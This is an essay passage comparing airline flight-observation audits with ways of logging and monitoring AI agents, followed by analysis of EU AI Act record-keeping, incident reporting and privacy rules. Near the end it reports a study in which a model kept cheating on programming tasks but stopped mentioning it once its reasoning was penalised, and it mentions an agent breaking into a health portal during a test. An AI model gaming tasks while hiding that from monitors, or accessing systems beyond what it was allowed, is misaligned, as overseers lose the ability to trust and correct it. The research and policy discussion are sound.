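The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) sets out the procedure for observers. Most are pilots from the airline itself, with perhaps 10 to 20% from outside. They train for two or three days, then have a trainer review their first one or two flights. They ask each crew for permission, and if the crew declines, they take another flight without asking questions. They make only brief notes in the cockpit, because filling in a form there would distract the pilots. They interrupt only if they think the flight is in serious and immediate danger. If the crew asks how it did, they politely decline to say. They don't record names, flight numbers or dates.

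After the flight, the observer fills in a form and writes a narrative, which can take three or four hours. Most forms follow the threat and error management model. A threat is something outside the crew's influence that makes the flight more complex, such as a storm or a late change of runway. An error is something the crew does or omits that departs from its own or the airline's intentions. An undesired aircraft state is a condition, such as an unstable approach, in which the crew's actions have clearly reduced the margin of safety. For each of these, the observer notes how the crew responded and what the outcome was.

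Flight Safety Foundation's *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) Provides Data on Threats and Errors* (2005) describes a first officer who entered a wrong waypoint in the flight computer before departure. The crew caught the error in a cross-check, so it had no consequence. On another flight, a captain who was meant to level off at about 22,000 feet pressed the altitude-hold button twice, which switched the function on and then off. Neither pilot noticed the error, but the captain saw that the aircraft had left its altitude and flew it back.

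A data analyst compares each form with its narrative and corrects the codes. People from the airline and the pilots' association then check the entries against the airline's manuals. If an observer has recorded a missed callout (a phrase a pilot says aloud at a given point) and the manual doesn't require one, the reviewers delete the error. This prevents observers from imposing their own habits, but it also means that a departure from the manual counts as an error even when a crew sensibly leaves out a pointless callout.

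The audits partly make up for this by counting how common each error is. The FAA suggests that if 5% of crews miss a callout, those crews may have a problem, but if 50% miss it, the problem is probably the callout. This quantifies the comparison between work-as-imagined and work-as-done that Hollnagel recommends. Finally, the airline reports the results and its planned changes to its pilots.

### What the audits found

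University of Texas researchers presented data from 1,310 flights by US airlines in 2004. Crews faced at least one threat on 90% of the flights and made at least one error on 64%. Air traffic control was the most common source of threats, affecting 47% of flights, and half of these threats were clearances that were hard to follow. Crews coped with 86% of the threats from air traffic control and mismanaged 14%. Accident reports can't provide the 86% figure. ICAO says crews catch most errors before they have any consequence, although Flight Safety Foundation gives no percentage for this.

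In its first audit, in 2009, IranAir found errors on 94% of flights, with up to 20 on one flight, and threats on 73%. Darby (2012), in *Drawing the Line*, reports that the airline then changed its training and some procedures, and that a second audit showed improvement in every subcategory of error. The audits covered at least 10 flights for each type of aircraft, but the FAA recommends 50 or more. A sample of 10 flights can easily miss a problem that occurs on one flight in ten, whereas a sample of 50 would almost certainly include it.

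The gap between 94% and 64% could exist even if IranAir's crews were no worse than the others. Observers at the two sets of airlines may have applied the definitions differently, and pilots have more chances to miss a callout at an airline whose manual requires more of them.

Continental reported a 70% fall in approaches that broke its stability rules between its 1996 and 2000 audits. The account comes from the manager responsible for the training, and there was no comparison group, but the fall is large. Smaller changes are harder to establish. In an example from the FAA, observers find unstable approaches on 16% of flights in one audit and 12% three years later, and the airline concludes that its changes worked. If each audit had covered 300 flights, the margin of error on that 4-point difference would be about ±5.5 points. The airline would need nearly 1,200 flights per audit to have an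 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The FAA also suggests tracking unstable approaches through FOQA between audits, which is the better test because flight data can cover thousands of landings.

### The same flight in both records

Suppose an observer had also been in the cockpit during the fast approach.

| What happened | In the flight data | In the observer's notes |
|---|---|---|
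| The aircraft flew at 158 knots at 900 feet | Exact speed, every second | "Fast below 1,000 feet", perhaps with a figure |
| The controller asked for 170 knots | No | Yes, as a threat |
| The captain said they would abandon the landing if still fast at 500 feet | No, because they didn't have to | Yes, as a way of managing the threat |
| The first officer missed a callout at 1,000 feet | No | Yes, as an error without consequence |
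| The captain accepted the request to avoid holding up other aircraft | No | Only if the captain said so |

The flight data show only that the crew broke a limit and recovered. The observer's notes include the plan that made the recovery likely. The captain's reason for accepting the request may be missing from both records. For such information, airlines also have the voluntary reports that pilots write about their own flights. The FAA credits these reports with revealing what pilots were thinking, which an observer can't see. But pilots can't report an error they didn't notice, such as the first officer's missed callout.

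According to Darby, IranAir's safety staff argued that flight data can't identify crews' behaviour or the circumstances around it, and that pilots on line checks, which they can fail, are under pressure to put on a good performance. They concluded that LOSA avoids both weaknesses. That is a fair description of what each method is for, but they didn't apply the methods to the same flights, so their comparison doesn't show how often an observer would have changed the interpretation of the data.

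### Why pilots wanted legal protection

A recording of every flight could be used to punish pilots for every lapse. US airlines and pilots' associations said they would stop taking part in FOQA unless the FAA wrote protection into its regulations, and in 2000 Congress told the FAA to propose such a rule. The FAA's proposal would have barred the agency from using the data for "punitive" enforcement but allowed "remedial" enforcement. Most commenters objected strongly, and the FAA dropped the distinction.

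The FAA's final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), bars the agency from using FOQA data in enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The protection covers only programmes that the FAA has approved. The airline has to send the FAA aggregate data and tell it about any corrective action, and it can lose approval if it fails to correct problems that the data reveal. Data from individual flights stay with the airline.

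The rule also doesn't shield a pilot from evidence the FAA obtains in other ways. In the fast approach, the agency could not have used the recorded 158 knots against the captain, but an FAA inspector in the cockpit could have reported the speed. The rule doesn't bind the airline as an employer either, but agreements between airlines and pilots' unions typically rule out punishment based on FOQA data unless the data reveal wilful misconduct or a serious violation of procedure.

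LOSA relies on similar agreements. An official of the international pilots' federation pointed out that six of the method's ten defining features protect the pilots. The LOSA Collaborative, a company that runs audits for airlines, works only for airlines that have signed an agreement with their pilots. By 2003, after more than 2,200 flights, it knew of no pilot who had been disciplined for something an observer saw. Klinect and colleagues credit the safeguards for this. They include the company's founder, so they have an interest in the claim. But a known case would probably have ended the pilots' cooperation, and airlines kept asking for audits.

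### Effects of being watched, and cost

The main objection to LOSA is that people fly differently when someone is watching. The FAA warns of "angel" performance if pilots think management is spying on them, and advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before an audit, because crews will be too sensitive. The high error rates are some reassurance, since crews trying to impress the observer would be unlikely to omit required callouts. But the audits can't show how many more errors the same crews make when no one is observing them.

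An airline could help to answer this by using flight data to compare approach speeds on observed flights with those on other flights on the same routes. LOSA's confidentiality rules make this comparison difficult, because observers must not record the flight number or date. Someone trusted by both sides, such as the gatekeeper, would have to hold a list of the observed flights and release only the two averages.

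The other objection is that audits are slow and expensive. An audit takes 6 to 12 months from planning to report, and the FAA recommends one every three years. Writing the narratives alone takes 900 to 1,200 hours for 300 flights. In 2005 the LOSA Collaborative charged between about $50,000 and $100,000, three quarters of it for checking and analysing the data and writing the report. LOSA Collaborative's *Continuous vs. Snapshot LOSA* describes an alternative in which observers collect data continuously. This avoids gaps of several years between audits, though observers would still see only a sample of flights.

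### Looking for success in routine flights

LOSA observers do collect good practice. Continental found that crews who say their actions aloud make fewer mistakes with the automation, and it shared such tips in a newsletter. But the main categories on the observers' form are threats, errors and undesired states. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Pressures, Adaptations and Manifestations Framework* (2022) argues that the language of aviation safety developed around failures and can't easily describe learning from success. In this framework, the controller's request in the fast approach would be a pressure, the captain's plan an adaptation, and the speed at each height a manifestation, whether or not it broke a limit.

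The framework is part of Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* effort, which began with a white paper in July 2021. The Foundation wants airlines to collect and analyse routine data as well as data about hazardous events, an approach similar to Safety-II. It has published case studies on topics such as aircraft rotation at take-off and the spacing between arriving and departing aircraft.

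American Airlines has tried to observe success directly. In 2018 it set up a Learning and Improvement Team, whose first members came from its LOSA observers, according to *Trailblazers into Safety-II*. Slides by American Airlines (2021) cover 96 observed flights and a series of interviews. Observers noted how crews learned, planned, adapted and coordinated, for example by asking the other pilot for input or sharing out tasks to even the workload. Broderick (2021), however, describes the team's focus as adherence to standard procedures. A programme that looked only for adherence would miss such adjustments and again treat the manual as the measure of good work.

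Finding successful adjustments in flight data is harder. In the invented example, software could search for approaches that were too fast at 1,000 feet and on target by 500 feet. It would find the captain's recovery, but also aircraft that slowed only because the wind changed. Airlines would need observers or calls to crews to find out how many recoveries involved a deliberate plan. In its 2024 fiscal year, NASA began research that includes data analytics and learning from all operations, as part of work on a prototype safety system due by 2028.

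### Who would observe an agent

The FAA believes the threat and error model can be applied to other work if experts in that work list its threats and errors. Continental has used LOSA methods with dispatchers and ground staff, and ICAO has adapted them for air traffic control. The model would fit the test repair reasonably well. A harness that cuts off `invoice.py` after 200 lines is a threat, because the agent didn't cause it. Editing the file as if it were complete is an error, and a wrong invoice total in the patch is an undesired state, which the developer may catch. But LOSA was designed for people observing people, and the aviation sources don't address who or what should observe an agent's work.

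An observer could spend time with the developers, learn why one of them chose one bug out of four, hear the question to the accountant, and see what happened between 10:03 and 10:41. The trace covers the run itself better, because the run lasts only 48 seconds, too fast for anyone to follow. This method would be as slow and expensive as LOSA, and the developers would need the same right to decline.

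Alternatively, a company could review a random sample of traces with the developers involved. This is like the gatekeeper's call, except that the traces are chosen at random instead of flagged. Fifty half-hour reviews would take 25 hours. They should happen within a day or two, before the developers forget why they stopped a run or accepted a patch. Even then, a developer may give a tidier account than an observer would have written.

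A second language model could read every run, but with only the trace it would be more like the airline's analysis software than the observer. It would probably miss the cut-off file for the same reason a human reading the trace would. If it could also see the developers' chats and screens, it could learn more about the surrounding work, but the developers would then be observed all day and could not refuse on a particular occasion, as a crew can. A company that tried this would need something like a gatekeeper to protect the developers.

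A company could test the three approaches on the same 50 repairs and count the threats and errors that only one of them found.

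## What record-keeping laws require and whom the records serve

The main AI laws don't require the company to make that comparison or keep any trace of the test repair. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the most explicit logging duty, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The list of high-risk uses includes recruitment but not repairing billing software. If the company bought an agent to sort job applications, the seller would be the system's provider under the Act and the company its deployer, and both would have to keep records.

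### What a high-risk system has to log

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use.

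For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list the events to log. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* advises companies to choose them based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment, so that they can detect departures from safe operation. This is a reasonable reading, but like most logging practice it starts from possible failures. Monitoring a system in use includes its ordinary runs, so a log of errors alone would probably not be enough. But the hiring agent's provider could argue that recording a time, an applicant number and a score for each application meets the requirement. Such a log might show that the agent rejected 260 of 300 applicants, but not what it had read about any of them.

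Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If cameras at a railway station capture 20,000 faces in a day and the system reports 12 matches, the log must include the input for those 12 but need not include the other 19,988. An analyst with only the minimum log could therefore study false matches but not missed ones, such as a wanted person the system failed to recognise. There is a good reason for this limit, since storing every traveller's face would be a serious intrusion.

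*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The paper proposes logging changes of authority, when a person checked the work, how people repaired misunderstandings, and who made the final decision. One of its examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal in 2024 held the airline liable for its website chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. A technical log could have shown that conversation as complete and free of errors.

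The proposed log would record some of the human work that agent traces leave out. The argument is less convincing as a reading of Article 12, because lawmakers required the identification of people for biometric systems but not for all high-risk systems.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the same duty for the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. If the hiring agent runs on the provider's servers, the company may control only its own part of the record, and the Act doesn't require anyone to combine the parts.

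The six-month minimum is short for a company that wants to learn from its logs. Suppose the company recruits every spring and the provider changes the model in summer. To find out the following spring whether the agent treats applicants differently, the company needs the previous spring's logs, which it may have deleted by the end of November. The minimum may also be too short for investigations, since OpenAI's review of incidents with its agents covered a longer period.

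Article 18 sets a longer period for the technical documentation, which includes the plan for monitoring the system. Providers have to keep it for ten years after the system goes on sale. Several years after a sale, an authority could therefore read how the provider meant to monitor the hiring agent but might find no record of what the agent did.

### New dates and unfinished standards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the logging duties from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the same dates for logging. Machinery will instead come under its own regulation, to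 which the European Commission must add matching requirements, including log-keeping, by August 2028.

Systems already on sale by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If the provider sells its first hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type without the new duties. This exemption may not last long for agents, because providers often replace the underlying model. The Omnibus's recitals (its explanatory introduction) don't settle whether a new model counts as a significant change.

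Because Article 12 is general, what goes into a log will largely depend on technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard that the EU has officially referenced, is presumed to comply. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025, and European standards bodies planned to adopt it. In July 2026 the EU still gave the delay in standards as a reason for the new dates. Meanwhile, developers can use OpenTelemetry's conventions, but these are also unfinished and carry no legal presumption of compliance.

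### Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents

The European Commission's *Article 72* is the part of the Act that comes closest to a duty to learn from ordinary use. It obliges the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the law. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes this monitoring as a review of experience to find any need for corrective or preventive action. The hiring agent's provider could meet the duty with monthly figures on accuracy and complaints, without studying how the agent and the recruiters reached their good decisions.

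Under the original Act, the Commission would have imposed one template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers can adapt the plan to their organisation, but comparing data between providers may become harder.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, summarises the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days after a death, and 2 days for widespread or severe incidents. An authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activemind.legal's *Article 73*. The provider must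 also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and these articles are in another chapter, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that no system counts as high-risk before December 2027 and that it has nothing to report until then.

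Some incidents may fall outside the Act because it doesn't cover testing before a system goes on the market, except in real-world conditions. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a European health portal instead of Australia's during an internal test, the parties could have argued over whether testing an agent with access to the live internet counted as testing in real-world conditions.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to track, document and report serious incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission has said a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance may make companies less reluctant to report, but it doesn't prevent an authority from acting on what the report contains.

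### Laws outside the EU's AI Act

American state laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) deal mainly with published safety plans and incident reports. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires published safety protocols, and it requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires a company to log what its agents do in ordinary use.

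The duty to keep operational records comes instead from laws on particular kinds of work. California's rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the systems' inputs and results for at least four years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs. EU financial law requires high-frequency traders to store every order they place, including cancelled ones. Under US health privacy law, an agent that opened patients' records in a hospital would leave entries in the audit log. All three sets of records cover routine events as well as breaches, because lawmakers wanted to be able to check any of them later.

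The table compares several of these duties. The last column concerns a legal duty, not what a careful company might do anyway.

| Duty | Context of ordinary successful runs | Who may read the record | Protection for people it exposes | Duty to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Some events, but no required context | Provider and deployer for the parts they hold; authorities on request | Data protection law, but no protection from enforcement | Deployer has to monitor the system |
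| EU monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Performance data | Provider; authorities on request | Same | Provider has to analyse the data for compliance |
| EU incident reports (Article 73) | No | Authorities | Same | Provider has to investigate each incident |
| California SB 53 | No | State officials; exempt from public records requests | Some protection for whistleblowers | State office has to publish yearly anonymised summaries |
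| California employment rules | Inputs and results of ordinary decisions | Employer; state officials and courts in a dispute | No special protection | No |

The EU's authorities can get evidence beyond the logs. The Omnibus generally puts the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge of supervising agents whose model and software come from the same company. The Office's inspectors may enter business premises in the EU, copy data and ask staff for explanations. The Office can also order a company to keep all the data the Office considers necessary, which could mean keeping logs for longer than the six months. But an order can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

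Information from these inspections may be used only for the purposes of the Act. Those purposes include fining companies, so the limit protects them much less than the American rule that keeps the FAA from using airlines' flight data in most enforcement actions.

### One record for accountability and learning

To hold someone accountable, an authority needs a fixed and complete record of who did what, including every breach. People who want to improve the work need routine cases, the circumstances of each, and frank explanations from those involved. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists both kinds of aim for incident reports, with early detection of risks alongside accountability.

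There is a good case for using one record, since keeping two costs more and they may contradict each other. A log that software writes also doesn't depend on anyone being brave enough to report what happened. Hospitals already keep access logs for privacy reasons, and researchers use them to study work. An independent record can also be used to check people's accounts before others learn from them. If the developers in the test repair describe a careful process but the trace contains only one test, run twice, their colleagues should know that before they copy the process.

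The case against relies on how people behave when a record can harm them. In 2001 Denmark made reporting by aviation staff compulsory, confidential and free of punishment for most errors. Danish air traffic control received about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Many of the 980 were minor, so a better measure is reports of aircraft coming too close together, which rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Making reports compulsory may explain part of the increase, but it is hard to explain why controllers had reported so few of these cases before unless they feared punishment.

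In 2005 Congress allowed American hospitals to share analyses of medical errors with specialist safety organisations and protected those analyses from use in lawsuits. The supreme courts of Kentucky, in 2014, and Florida, in 2017, held that this protection didn't cover incident records that state law required hospitals to keep or report. A hospital that used one set of records both to comply with state law and to share with safety organisations could therefore lose the protection. An AI company would have the same difficulty if it tried to protect logs that Article 12 requires it to have.

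Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning worse evidence of what the model is doing. In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it sometimes cheated, and used a second model to penalise reasoning that mentioned cheating. The trained model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it. The experiment used one company's models, but the risk seems general enough that developers should be careful about training on the records they want to learn from.

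Fear therefore distorts people's statements more than it distorts log entries written by software. It can still affect the logs, though, because people decide what the software records. Under a law as general as Article 12, a company that expects inspectors to read its logs has a reason to record little beyond the minimum, and can do so without breaking any rule.

A company could keep the harness's log rows for the authorities and store people's explanations separately with a gatekeeper, as airlines do. If recruiters explained why they overruled the hiring agent on a random sample of applications, the gatekeeper could pass on the patterns without the names. The AI Act doesn't protect these explanations, so an inspector could ask for them too. The EU has provided this kind of protection in its 2014 regulation on reporting in civil aviation, which requires organisations to analyse reports and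 largely bars authorities and employers from using them to punish honest mistakes.

### Privacy, staff monitoring and trade secrets

Even a company that wants to learn from its logs may not be allowed to. The EU's general data protection law requires companies to collect personal data for stated purposes and to keep them in identifiable form only as long as those purposes need. The hiring agent's traces may contain whole CVs. If the company keeps the traces only to meet the Act's logging duty, it can't assume it may also use them to study how its recruiters work.

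The people who handle the data have rights as well. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a Finnish bank employee, also a customer of the bank, who wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer data. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why they had done so, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. Even then, the colleagues' interests had to be taken into account. An applicant who asked a company about the hiring agent's record might similarly learn when and why someone reviewed the application, but not who did.

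Employers also have to inform workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's text of Article 26. Countries may go further, and in Germany a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' performance. If the company used a language model to rate its recruiters from its traces, that system would need logs too, because the Act lists evaluating workers as a high-risk use.

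Trade secrets restrict companies' access to each other's traces. A full trace of the hiring agent contains the provider's instructions to the model, which competitors would like to see. Authorities have to keep such material confidential, but the deployer has no general right to the provider's logs. Under the amended Article 25, a provider and the suppliers of its models and tools have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. These agreements could give the provider the part of a handoff's record that it lacks, but the requirement doesn't cover most free and open-source tools or give the deployer any access.

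Data protection law also makes comparisons over long periods harder, because it is often safest for a company to delete logs when the six months end. The company could instead keep only each application's steps, outcome and model version, which would be enough to see whether a new model rejected more applicants or skipped a step. But with only 300 applicants, an unusual sequence of steps might still identify one of them, so the company might have to group rare sequences together, which would hide some of the unusual successes it would most like to study.
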